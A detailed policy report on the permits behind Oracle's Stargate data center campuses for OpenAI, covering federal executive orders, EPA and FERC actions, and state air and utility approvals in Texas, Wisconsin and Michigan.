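# Oracle's Stargate data centers and the Trump administration's permitting policy

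## Oracle's campuses and the permits they needed before July 2025

Oracle, an American software and cloud computing company, has since 2025 been the main tenant of very large data center campuses for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The campuses belong to Stargate, a building program that OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced at the White House on January 21, 2025. Most of them will draw a gigawatt or more, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The campuses first need approval for their land use, emissions and power supply. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14318 (the July order) to speed up the federal share of those approvals. How much the order could help Oracle depends on how large that share was and what the federal government had already changed by then.

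### Stargate and Oracle's part in it

When it was announced, Stargate was a new company that intended to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years, including $100 billion immediately. Its first shareholders, according to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project*, were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. The name was being used more loosely by September 2025, when the partners announced five more sites. SoftBank (2025) described Stargate as OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform" and counted projects with CoreWeave, another computing provider, towards its total of nearly 7 gigawatts.

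At a typical campus, a developer secures the land, raises money for the buildings and constructs them. Oracle leases and equips the buildings, and OpenAI buys the computing. *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data center directory, lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Epoch AI projects that by the end of 2028 the site will hold the equivalent of about 5.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of AI computing.

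The split matters for permits because the developer and its power suppliers usually file the applications, so Oracle's name may not be on them. In one exception, Oracle said in June 2026 that it had applied to run the New Mexico campus on Bloom Energy fuel cells instead of gas turbines and diesel generators, according to Lopez (2026), in *Oracle changes power plan for Project Jupiter data center to lower emissions*. Tenant and developer can also get into a dispute over a late power supply. In September 2026, Oracle sent the New Mexico developer a force majeure notice, which a party to a contract uses to invoke events outside its control, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*.

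These are the campuses where Oracle is the tenant. The list leaves out two of the five sites announced in September 2025 (Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas) because they are SoftBank projects.

| Campus | Developer | Planned power | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | about 1.2 GW | Partly in operation, construction continuing |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage Data Centers | about 1.4 GW | Under construction |
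| Doña Ana County, New Mexico ("Project Jupiter") | BorderPlex Digital Assets and STACK Infrastructure | more than 2 GW, generated on site | Under construction, permitting unfinished in October |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage Data Centers | close to 1 GW | Under construction |
| Saline Township, Michigan ("The Barn") | Related Digital | about 1.4 GW | Under construction |

Abilene is the oldest of the five. Crusoe started building there in the summer of 2024, and Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* ranks it first among the data center projects under construction in the state. In June 2026, *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026) reported the groundbreaking at Saline Township, for a 250-acre campus with about 700 union workers. The New Mexico project is the least settled. It is expected to cost nearly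 $165 billion and still lacked state environmental approval in July 2026, according to *Oracle releases new energy-specific proposals for "Project Jupiter" in Santa Teresa* (Zepeda, 2026). Three months later, Searchlight New Mexico's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) reported another delay to a permitting proceeding, in the same week that Oracle executives flew in to give an update on construction.

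### Who approves a data center

A township, city or county decides whether zoning allows a field to become an industrial campus, and then reviews the site plan. A Google project in Michigan, unconnected with Oracle, illustrates how important local approval can be. The Van Buren Township planning commission's vote in October 2026 was the last major permitting hurdle for the 1-gigawatt campus, according to House (2026), in *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center*. But by the end of November, Wayne County had halted work at the site, according to Blitchok (2026), in *Data center news*. The article also reported an Oracle executive's admission that the industry had mishandled the introduction of the Saline Township campus.

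Local boards also control some of the tax breaks. Saline Township's trustees voted unanimously in July 2026 to give Oracle a tax abatement, but capped it at the project's original cost of $4.8 billion, according to *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement* (Lee, 2026). A month earlier, Obando had put the campus's cost at $16 billion.

The federal Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before it builds a significant new source of air pollution. In most places a state agency handles the application, under rules that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved. The review becomes more demanding as the expected emissions rise. State utility commissions have a separate say over the rates, contracts and power plants of the utilities they regulate, which gives them influence over who pays when a campus joins the grid. Oracle has tried to address concerns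 about those costs in Michigan. WJR's *Oracle Details Benefits, Resource Plans for Saline Data Center Project* (2026) reports that the company plans to cover its own electricity costs and invest in grid upgrades and battery storage.

On-site power, also known as behind-the-meter power, is electricity that a campus generates for its own use. It lets a developer build without waiting for the utility to find enough capacity, but the developer needs an air permit for what amounts to a power station. A campus on the grid might need one only for backup generators. On-site power has spread quickly and runs mainly on gas. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the campaign group Better Data Center Project, counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers, though developers will not build all of it.

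The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies only to federal agencies, which must study the environmental effects of a major action before they approve, fund or carry it out. An agency unsure whether the effects will be significant writes an environmental assessment. If it expects significant effects, it writes a much longer environmental impact statement. The agency can skip both documents for actions under a categorical exclusion, which covers a class of actions it has found normally harmless, but the underlying approval is still required. A state air permit does not trigger NEPA, even though federal law requires the permit, because a state agency issues it.

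FAST-41 helps large projects by coordinating the federal agencies that review them. Congress created it in Title 41 of the FAST Act, a 2015 transportation law. A project's sponsor applies to the federal Permitting Council, which manages the coordination and publishes a timetable for the agencies' decisions. The sponsor can complain if an agency misses a date, but the project still needs all the same approvals.

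A campus on private land with its own power plant may therefore need few federal approvals, and those tend to concern peripheral parts of the project. The Army Corps of Engineers must approve the filling of certain streams and wetlands, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees interstate gas pipelines, and a pipe or power line across public land needs the consent of the agency that manages it.

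### Biden's order on federal sites

The first federal attempt to speed up AI data centers was Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), was meant to put "frontier" data centers on federal land, meaning those able to develop models at or near the state of the art. The Departments of Defense and Energy were each to look for at least three sites by the end of February, invite proposals by the end of March and announce winners by June 30. The companies would aim to start construction by January 1, 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027. Agencies would try to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025. They would assign staff to the NEPA reviews and prepare one general study of data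 centers for the site reviews to build on.

The land carried conditions, which the two departments were to write into the leases so far as their legal authority and the national interest allowed:

- **Energy.** The company had to procure enough new clean power for the data center's planned needs, matched to its consumption hour by hour and deliverable to the site. Fossil fuel plants qualified only if they captured and permanently stored at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. The company also paid for transmission lines and for the government's own environmental reviews.
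- **Security.** It had to follow federal standards for physical, cyber and supply-chain security, including protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also had to report its sources of capital, and the departments could require it to exclude particular investors.
- **Model evaluation.** It had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, then a unit of the Commerce Department, on research and evaluation of models developed or run at the site, so that the institute could assess their risks to national security and other significant dangers.

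Other, lesser terms covered American-made chips and computing time for small firms. The evaluation clause is unusual in permitting policy because it tied a land lease to the testing of software inside the building, which zoning approvals and air permits don't do.

The faster permits and the conditions in Biden's order applied only to federal sites, so they did not affect Oracle's Abilene campus, where Crusoe was already building on private land. Even on federal sites, states regulated air quality, and the EPA's task was to advise state and local permitting authorities and help applicants deal with them. The order remained in force for six months after Biden left office, until section 4 of Trump's July 2025 order revoked it, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by Counsel Stack.

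### The energy emergency and the promise to Stargate

Trump took a different approach on his first day in office. Executive Order 14156, *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (Federal Register, 2025), declared the country's energy supply inadequate and told agencies to use any lawful emergency powers they had to expand it. They were to make full use of these powers, including the Army Corps' emergency procedures for water permits and emergency consultation under the Endangered Species Act. The order defines energy as oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, moving water and critical minerals, and it covers pipelines as a means of transport. It does not mention wind or solar power. It also does not mention data centers, although it cites the energy demands of "the next generation of technology".

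A day later, at the White House launch of Stargate, Trump (2025) said, "I'm going to help a lot through emergency declarations," in *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*. He added that the companies would be able to generate electricity at their own plants. Two days later, at Davos, he promised emergency declarations for power plants beside AI data centers so that construction could start almost immediately. Utility Dive quotes him as saying he could "get the approvals done myself".

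That was true of federal approvals at most. The emergency order relies on powers agencies already have under other laws, and it does not let a president issue a Texas air permit or rezone a Michigan township. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, told Trump at the launch that the project would be impossible without the president, then said that the first data centers were already under construction in Texas, with ten buildings of half a million square feet each. Work at Abilene, the first campus, had begun the previous summer, before either Biden's or Trump's order.

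The national energy emergency is still in force. Trump extended it for a year in January 2026, again blaming part of the shortage on "harmful State and local policies" (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy*, 2026).

### The Interior Department's emergency procedures

The Interior Department, which manages much of the country's public land, turned the declaration into working rules on April 23, 2025. These rules are separate from the July order and came three months earlier. The main document, *Alternative Arrangements for NEPA Compliance* (Department of the Interior, 2025), relies on an existing regulation, 43 CFR 46.150, which lets Interior officials adopt a substitute form of NEPA review before taking urgent action in an emergency. The White House Council on Environmental Quality (2025) authorized the arrangements by letter the same day.

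An applicant has to ask for the fast track in writing, and only the department's most senior officials can grant it. After that the procedure depends on the expected harm:

| | Significant effects unlikely | Significant effects likely |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Environmental assessment | Environmental impact statement |
| Time allowed | About 14 days from a complete application | About 28 days from public notice |
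| Usual time, by Interior's account | Up to one year | About two years |
| Public comment | Not required | Usually about 10 days, plus one public meeting |

For the larger projects, Interior also drops the draft statement, the comments on that draft and the waiting period before a final decision. The public can therefore comment on a project at the outset but not on the department's analysis of it. Companion procedures shorten two other reviews. State and tribal historic preservation officers get seven days to comment, and an Interior bureau can proceed to its decision after notifying the Fish and Wildlife Service that it is using emergency consultation on endangered species (Department of the Interior, 2025).

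The same release promised to cut a process of several years to "just 28 days at most". A later set of questions and answers from the Department of the Interior (2025) explains that the limit applies only to Interior's own work under three statutes, so a project that needs other federal, state or local permits may take longer. The Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and all state and local laws still apply. To be eligible, a project must need an approval from Interior and must either involve one of the listed energy sources or generate or transmit electricity, but wind and solar projects are excluded.

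A data center building does not qualify, and neither does a gas plant on private land that needs no approval from the Interior Department. A gas pipeline across public land could qualify. Among Oracle's campuses, this matters in practice for the one in New Mexico because of its fuel supply.

The procedures may not be lawful. Columbia Law School's *Interior Clears a Path for Fossil Fuel Development without Environmental Review* (2025) notes that the regulation allows alternative arrangements only for actions needed "to control the immediate impacts of the emergency". It also questions how urgent an emergency can be if applicants may choose whether to take part. The first point looks stronger, because a new mine or pipeline takes years to deliver anything and can hardly control an immediate impact. Interior would presumably answer that the president has declared the emergency and the Council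 on Environmental Quality has approved the response.

A group of states sued over the energy emergency on May 9, 2025. They first sued Trump, the Army Corps and the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation, then added Interior in January 2026, according to E&E News' *Blue states sue Interior for bypassing NEPA, ESA*. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Energy Emergency Executive Order* records that the government moved to dismiss the case in March 2026. The judge weighing that motion has remarked on the difficulty of reviewing one directive "that sets in motion hundreds of agency decisions", according to Law360's *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions*.

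## The July 2025 plan and order, and what agencies did with them

On July 23, 2025, three months after Interior adopted its emergency procedures, the White House published the AI Action Plan and Trump signed the July order. The order turns most of the plan's permitting recommendations into instructions to federal agencies. It does not rely on the energy emergency.

The plan's second part, on infrastructure, argues that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid, and that environmental permitting makes it "almost impossible" to build fast enough, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

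### Which projects qualify

The order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), covers two kinds of project. A "Data Center Project" needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for training or running AI models, simulation or generating synthetic data. A "Covered Component Project" supplies or manufactures things data centers depend on, such as power lines, gas pipelines, turbines, chips and networking equipment. The list of power sources includes gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment and other "dispatchable baseload" sources, but does not mention wind or solar.

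Either kind becomes a Qualifying Project by passing any one of four tests:

- The sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending, as determined by the Commerce Secretary.
- The project adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load.
- It protects national security.
- The Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

A data center that meets the order's definition has in effect already met the 100-megawatt minimum. The $500 million test matters more for projects such as pipelines, which use little electricity. Oracle's campuses qualify easily, since even the smallest, at close to 1 gigawatt, is almost ten times the 100-megawatt minimum.

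Qualifying does not mean a project is approved. The order directs agencies to act within existing law and creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not use it to sue a slow agency.

### Money, environmental reviews and timetables

Under the order, the Commerce Secretary must launch a program of financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. Almost six months later, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, still said that agencies "will identify and offer" this support.

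Federal money can bring a private project under NEPA. The statute makes an exception for aid whose use the agency does not sufficiently control, and the order presumes that aid below 50 percent of a project's total cost falls within that exception. The Saline Township campus has a reported cost of $16 billion, so the presumption would cover a federal loan of almost $8 billion. A court might reject the presumption, because the statutory test is control and a lender providing 40 percent of the money could demand a good deal of control.

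For other federal decisions, the order relies on categorical exclusions. Agencies had ten days to list existing exclusions that other agencies could borrow, and the Council on Environmental Quality was to coordinate new ones for Qualifying Projects. The AI Action Plan recommends the same two steps.

The plan would also extend FAST-41 to every eligible data center and associated energy project. Under the order, a federal agency identifies a project to the Permitting Council, whose director may then list it as a "transparency project" and publish a review schedule. The director also helps eligible projects gain "covered" status. Besides coordination, FAST-41 sets a two-year deadline for filing lawsuits, according to Arnold & Porter's *Data Centers and Permitting Reform* (2025). Lenders may value this deadline more than the published schedule, but it protects only federal approvals, and challenges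 to state air permits follow state rules.

### Federal land

The order directs Interior and Energy to offer sites to data center developers after consulting industry. The Defense Department is to lease land on military bases competitively where it considers this useful. Once Interior and Energy have identified sites, agencies are to carry out a single endangered species consultation covering common construction activities over the next ten years, so that each project would not have to start from scratch.

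This part of the order suits companies that are still looking for a site, but Oracle's developers secure their own land. The EPA's separate task of finding contaminated industrial sites for reuse also suits companies that need a site.

### A gigawatt campus on private land

Suppose a developer plans a 1.2-gigawatt campus on farmland it owns, with its own gas plant and no federal funding. The campus is a Qualifying Project because its load is twelve times the 100-megawatt threshold. But the county decides on the land use and a state agency issues the air permit, so there is no NEPA review to shorten and no federal decision to schedule under FAST-41.

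Suppose the developer has to fill part of a protected stream to fit in the last two buildings. This requires a permit from the Army Corps, and the order can help with that. It could also help if the gas pipeline had to cross federal land. But the time saved still depends on the slowest approval. If the air permit takes a year, cutting the stream permit from six months to two will not open the campus any earlier.

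The EPA and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) could affect the campus even without a stream or a pipeline crossing. The EPA writes rules that state air agencies follow, and FERC can change the terms on which large customers use the interstate grid.

### The Army Corps' wetlands permits

A nationwide permit gives advance approval to a class of minor work in streams and wetlands, so developers do not need individual permits. The AI Action Plan proposed exploring one for data centers. If the Corps adopted it, the permit was to cover sites as large as modern AI campuses and let developers start construction without notifying the Corps. The July order was more tentative, giving the Army 180 days to decide whether such a permit was needed.

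The Corps finished its new set of nationwide permits on January 8, 2026. It renewed 56 permits and added one (U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, 2026). The new permit is for fish passages, according to Troutman's *US Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Package* (2026). Data centers are instead named as an example in an existing permit for commercial and institutional developments. The law firm Sidley calls this a "modest approach" in *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications* and notes that the Corps declined more substantial changes that some stakeholders wanted.

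The Army Corps of Engineers did not adopt the special data center permit suggested in the plan. The only new permit in its package concerns fish, though an Oracle campus could use one of the reissued permits for small amounts of fill in streams or wetlands. *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands*, from the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), overstates the change by describing it as a separate permit pathway for data centers. The package did not originate with the July order, since the Corps had proposed it in June 2025.

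### The EPA's air rules

The order directs the EPA to speed up permitting on federal and non-federal land by changing its regulations under the Clean Air Act and other laws. This is probably the order's most important instruction for a private campus, because it can change what a state agency must require of a developer. The table lists the main air measures and their status in autumn 2026.

| Subject | Change | Status |
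|---|---|---|
| Building before a permit | Developers could build parts of a site that emit no pollution before receiving an air permit | Proposed in May 2026 |
| Minor air permits | States could decide whether to require public notice and a 30-day comment period | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Acid Rain Program | The program does not apply to power plants with no connection to the public grid | Guidance issued in July 2026 |
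| Temporary gas turbines | Some portable turbines could count as mobile equipment, with easier permitting | Under consideration in September 2026 |

The guidance was already in effect in mid-October, but the rule changes were still proposals, according to Jones's *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift* (2026).

The first proposal concerns New Source Review, which requires an air permit before construction. The existing rule bars a company without a permit from doing certain permanent work on an emissions unit, such as laying foundations or underground pipework (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers*, 2026). The EPA wants to narrow the definition of "begin actual construction" so that the ban covers only the polluting parts of a site. It previewed this idea in September 2025 guidance (Perkins Coie, *Accelerating AI Infrastructure*, 2026). The requirements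 for the polluting equipment itself would stay the same (Sidley, *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects*, 2026).

The NRDC Action Fund, NRDC's political arm, argues in its campaign letter *Help Stop Data Centers from Polluting Your Air* that a regulator will find it very hard to refuse a permit once a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a site, and that the public would get its say too late. The argument is serious for data centers in particular because the computing halls, which account for most of the buildings, emit nothing. A developer could perhaps finish much of a campus before the state had ruled on the turbines meant to power it. The state could still refuse the permit or demand better pollution controls, and the developer would bear the loss, but it is uncertain whether officials would do so when the campus was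 nearly complete.

The proposal on minor permits affects public participation more directly. A minor air permit covers a source whose emissions stay below the "major source" threshold. Federal rules currently require notice and a comment period, and the EPA would leave both to the states. The agency says this will empower states, while environmentalists say it will silence communities (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA proposal could sideline the public on data center permits*). *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback* (Jones, 2026) reports that the EPA received more than 4,200 comments by the August deadline.

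The effect would vary by state, because a state could keep its own notice requirement. It would also depend on how many large projects qualify as minor. Environmental groups accuse data center companies of dividing or limiting their projects to stay under the threshold (Harder, 2026, *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers*). One permit for the power supplier VoltaGrid allows 49.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year in an area where the threshold is 50 tons.

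All five Oracle campuses were under construction before the EPA had finished either rule, so neither proposal helped them start. Final rules could still help with later phases. The Acid Rain guidance is relevant mainly to the New Mexico project because of its on-site power, though EPA (2026) limits the guidance to plants not connected to a public grid.

### FERC and the connection of large loads

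A campus that buys power from the grid needs a utility to connect it and often to build new lines. Utilities and states have mostly handled requests to connect, while FERC regulates interstate transmission. The AI Action Plan recommends improving the grid and finding new ways for large customers to manage their power use at critical times. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers* that neither the plan nor the July order gives FERC an express instruction.

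Separately, on October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used a power in the Department of Energy Organization Act to send FERC an early-stage proposal for a rule that would standardize the procedures and agreements for connecting large loads. Utilities would study a new data center together with nearby power plants, because a plant beside the campus can reduce the need for new lines. According to the think tank Institute for Progress, or IFP (2026), the proposal set out 14 principles, including faster connection for customers willing to use less power when the grid is short of it.

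On June 18, 2026, FERC sent "show cause" orders to six regional grid operators instead of writing the rule, requiring each to defend its existing terms or explain how it would change them. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to California's operator, found that the current terms appeared to be unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory, and gave the operator 60 days to answer. It suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that connects at more than 69 kilovolts and has a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, half the July order's threshold.

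The California order calls for clear application and study procedures, services suited to customers that can reduce their demand or have a power plant on site, and agreements that keep the cost of new lines from shifting to other customers. Without such agreements, a utility that builds lines for a campus that then uses less power than promised will try to recover the cost from other customers, including households.

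The orders did not change any operator's terms, according to Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026). *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) describes FERC as stopping short of what the administration wanted, though the Department of Energy (2026) welcomed the result as "an important step". Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

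States' powers have already limited what a grid operator can do. In October 2026, FERC rejected most of a plan from PJM, which operates the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. PJM wanted to cut power to large customers that did not bring matching new generation. FERC said this intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). On November 16, the major grid operators filed new proposals. PJM now wants to study large loads and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

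FERC's orders do not cover Oracle's two Texas campuses, because the state's main grid operator is not among the six that FERC lists. The New Mexico campus is expected to generate its own power. The Wisconsin and Michigan campuses are in the territory of the Midcontinent operator, MISO, which did receive an order, but the benefit to them may be small. In its California order, FERC says it does not intend to disrupt existing commercial arrangements and wants reforms for the future. If the MISO order takes the same approach, campuses already under construction will largely keep the deals they have.

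### Speed, oversight and China

The administration argues that delay will make the United States lose its lead over China. When Harder asked whether the administration's changes could increase pollution, the White House did not address the concern and said that Trump was making data centers "engines of growth and opportunity" while securing American dominance in AI. The Data Center Coalition, which represents most developers of AI infrastructure, supports faster federal permitting and says it is compatible with strong environmental safeguards. It did not answer Harder's questions about the specific rule changes.

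Competition with China may be a good reason to build quickly, but it does not show which approvals are causing the delay. IFP's evidence suggests that the delay is in connecting to the grid. IFP cites about 70 gigawatts of large-load requests at the utility Dominion, nearly three times the company's record demand, and argues that long waits push developers towards private power plants or sites abroad. A NEPA exclusion does not shorten those waits, but FERC's work, which began outside the July order, might.

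Critics often treat the measures as a single attack on environmental law. Michael Gerrard, the founder of Columbia University's climate law center, told Harder that Trump was "attempting a wholesale bypass". Inside Climate News' *Trump's AI Action Plan Waives Federal Environmental Rules* reported environmentalists' early fears of a nationwide water permit that would let companies build data centers without first notifying the public, but the Corps did not create one. Critics have a stronger case against the EPA's two proposals, which would reduce or postpone public comment on air pollution at private sites, where a state permit may be the only environmental review a campus gets.

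Faster permitting also carries a legal risk for developers. NRDC argues that the Clean Air Act forbids starting construction before getting a permit. If the EPA adopts its construction rule and a court agrees with NRDC, a company that relied on the rule could be left with a half-built campus and no valid permit. Lenders might not accept that risk, even if the developer does.

### The conditions that went with Biden's order

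The July order revoked Executive Order 14141 and with it the clean power, security and model evaluation terms for leases on federal land. It still allows agencies to offer federal sites but doesn't replace most of those terms. Defense Department leases remain subject to security considerations. The AI Action Plan calls for keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of AI infrastructure. It also calls for new technical standards for high-security data centers, but these are meant for military and intelligence work.

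The revocation removed no safeguards from Oracle's private campuses, but the government gave up a standing requirement it could have imposed on any company that wanted federal land. Model testing continues by other means. The AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, is responsible for reaching voluntary agreements with AI companies, according to the House Science Committee. A company can leave such an agreement without losing its site. Biden's clean power terms were demanding, though, and some developers might have preferred private land to a federal site with those terms.

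IFP proposes a similar exchange for grid connections, which would also cover private campuses. A data center would connect sooner if it agreed to reduce its demand when necessary and met binding security standards for the systems that affect the grid. IFP reasons that because software controls the chips' power use, a large AI campus can drop or add a gigawatt in a fraction of a second, much faster than an aluminum smelter can change its consumption. An attacker who took over the controls could do this repeatedly to destabilize the grid. IFP cites a British government test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a power plant's cooling system in 3 of 10 attempts, though it accepts that this does not prove such an attack would succeed against a secure plant.

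The security half of that bargain has made less progress than the speed half. FERC did not include cybersecurity among the changes it asked California's grid operator to address in June. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the grid, has issued voluntary guidance and promised to file binding standards by the end of 2026. IFP expects data centers will not have to comply with them until at least 2028.

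## State permits in Texas, Wisconsin and Michigan, 2024 to 2026

By the time Trump signed the July order, Texas had approved ten gas turbines and 62 diesel generators at Abilene without notifying neighboring residents. Oracle's campuses in Wisconsin and Michigan will take power from the grid, so their schedules have depended on state utility commissions.

### How a minor air permit works in Texas

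The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) issues air permits in the state. *The Great Power Secession* (Hester 2026) describes the permit options as a ladder, with more review at each higher rung.

| Route | What it covers | Public notice for the individual site | Use at Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit by rule | Small, common sources, including emergency engines | None | 62 diesel generators |
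| Standard permit | Power equipment that meets preset conditions and stays below the major-source threshold | None | 10 gas turbines |
| Major permit | Sources above the threshold | Notice and a comment period | Pending application for 41 turbines and 18 generators |

A permit by rule is a regulation that sets conditions for a type of equipment. An owner who meets the conditions doesn't need an individually written permit, and neighbors cannot ask for a hearing. A standard permit works much the same way for larger equipment, and a developer can register under it within weeks. The public could comment when TCEQ adopted the standard permit for power plants in 2007, but not on the individual plants that have used it since.

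Both routes depend on the site's emissions staying below the threshold for a major construction permit. For many plants the threshold is 250 tons a year of any one pollutant, and it is lower where the air is already poor. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that greenhouse gas emissions alone cannot trigger the permit requirement.

The developer calculates how much its equipment could emit in a year, taking into account any binding limit on running time. A large diesel generator that emits 40 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour would emit about 175 tons if it ran all year. If the permit limits it to 100 hours of testing and outages, it would emit 2 tons, and 62 such generators would emit 124 tons. This method is reasonable for equipment that rarely runs, but the result depends heavily on the assumed hours.

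### What Texas approved at Abilene

*Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* (Meszaros, 2025), by the developer's consultant, was sent to TCEQ and lists the equipment, including 62 emergency generators of 2 to 3 megawatts each, or about 170 megawatts together. TCEQ issued the standard permit for the ten turbines on January 22, 2025, the day after the White House launch of Stargate and six months before the July order. The applicant was a company called Abilene DC 1, and Crusoe employees handled the paperwork.

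The same papers describe the site as a major source of nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds under a different permit, the federal operating permit. TCEQ also issues this permit, which collects the rules a plant must follow once it runs. Its threshold for a major source is generally 100 tons, so a plant that emits between 100 and 250 tons of a pollutant can be a minor source for its construction permit but a major one for its operating permit, as appears to be the case here. The operating permit does require public notice, but it was still a draft in August 2025, seven months after TCEQ approved the turbines.

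The July order could not have changed these approvals. The EPA's later proposal to let states drop public notice for minor permits would also make little difference to registrations like these, because Texas already gives no public notice for them.

### The Floodlight investigation

Reporters from the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight reviewed Texas air permits, filmed the Abilene plant with a thermal camera and interviewed neighbors and former regulators for the 2026 investigation *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*. They found that at least 38 Texas data centers had received minor permits for on-site power since 2024. Those permits cover more than 2,100 backup diesel generators, which may emit nearly 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

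More than half of the data centers had estimated emissions just below the level that would have required public input and a fuller review. A longer version of the story in the Texas Tribune cites a CyrusOne site in Whitney with an estimate of 249.1 tons against a limit of 250. Vantage received permission for 99.8 tons at a site near San Antonio, against a limit of 100. So many estimates just below the limits suggest that developers worked backwards from them, though designing a site to stay under a threshold is legal and can reduce pollution.

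The minor permits at Abilene allow more than 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases and 1,000 tons of other pollutants a year. The 1,000 tons cover several pollutants combined, so each could still be below its threshold. Crusoe told Floodlight that it will use the 360-megawatt turbine plant only for backup, although the plant's permit allows continuous use.

Omaira Garcia, an Air Force veteran, lives about 500 yards from the plant. She told Floodlight that she learned of the project only after construction began, when clouds of dust reached her home. She later tried to sell the house and got no offers. Her neighbor Paul Daniel, 81, has lived in his house for 44 years. He said that nobody had told him about the project either, and that the home he meant to leave to his children had lost much of its value.

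Crusoe replied that it takes quality-of-life concerns seriously and that its investments are paying for fire trucks, school expansions and road improvements. OpenAI did not respond. TCEQ did not answer specific questions about the findings but said it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules, including those on public participation.

### The Abilene expansion

The year after obtaining the minor permits, the developers applied for a major permit for 41 more turbines and 18 more generators. This application requires a comment period, an extensive environmental review and the most effective available pollution controls on the new turbines. Floodlight does not identify a tenant for the added capacity, so the expansion should not be counted as Oracle's.

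Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, argues that the developers should have put everything into one application. EPA policy requires regulators to assess a project as a whole, and the agency's handbooks call minor permits obtained ahead of a major one "sham permits". The legal issue is what the developers were planning when they first applied. James Doty, who worked at TCEQ for nearly 30 years, doubts that the expansion was a late decision. Floodlight also found promotional material from May 2025 that mentioned contracts for 1.2 gigawatts of power by the end of that year.

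This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the material appeared four months after the turbine permit and contracts for 1.2 gigawatts could include power from the grid. Neither Floodlight nor the Texas Tribune reports that a regulator or court has found a violation.

The July order might still affect the expansion if the EPA's proposed construction rule takes effect before the state decides on the turbines. Floodlight does not report any federal help with the application.

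### Shackelford County

Vantage's campus in Shackelford County, Oracle's other Texas site, would need TCEQ's approval for any gas generators it installs. Texas, not the July order, has given developers a reason to prefer generators to the grid. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, lets the grid operator order large customers with substantial on-site generation to cut their demand or run their own plants in an emergency. According to Hester, a draft state rule from March 2026 would also require financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or about $70 million for a 1.4-gigawatt campus. A campus with no grid connection avoids both, along with years of connection studies.

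### Port Washington's transmission lines

The Port Washington campus, also known as Project Lighthouse, is designed for about 900 megawatts of computing equipment and 1.3 gigawatts of total demand. It needs new high-voltage lines, which American Transmission Company (ATC) cannot build without a certificate from the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin. The plan covers roughly 90 to 107 miles of new and upgraded lines and four or five substations, according to the commission's *Ozaukee Co. Distribution Interconnection Project*. State rules require an environmental impact statement for the plan, so it gets a long environmental study without NEPA.

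ATC first applied in September 2025, hoping to break ground in May 2026 and supply the campus by December 2027. After two months of discussion about missing information, the commission opened a case on an application dated November 14, according to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Notice of Proceeding* (2026). The commission declared the application complete on December 15, which started a 180-day deadline for a decision. The chair could extend that deadline by another 180 days.

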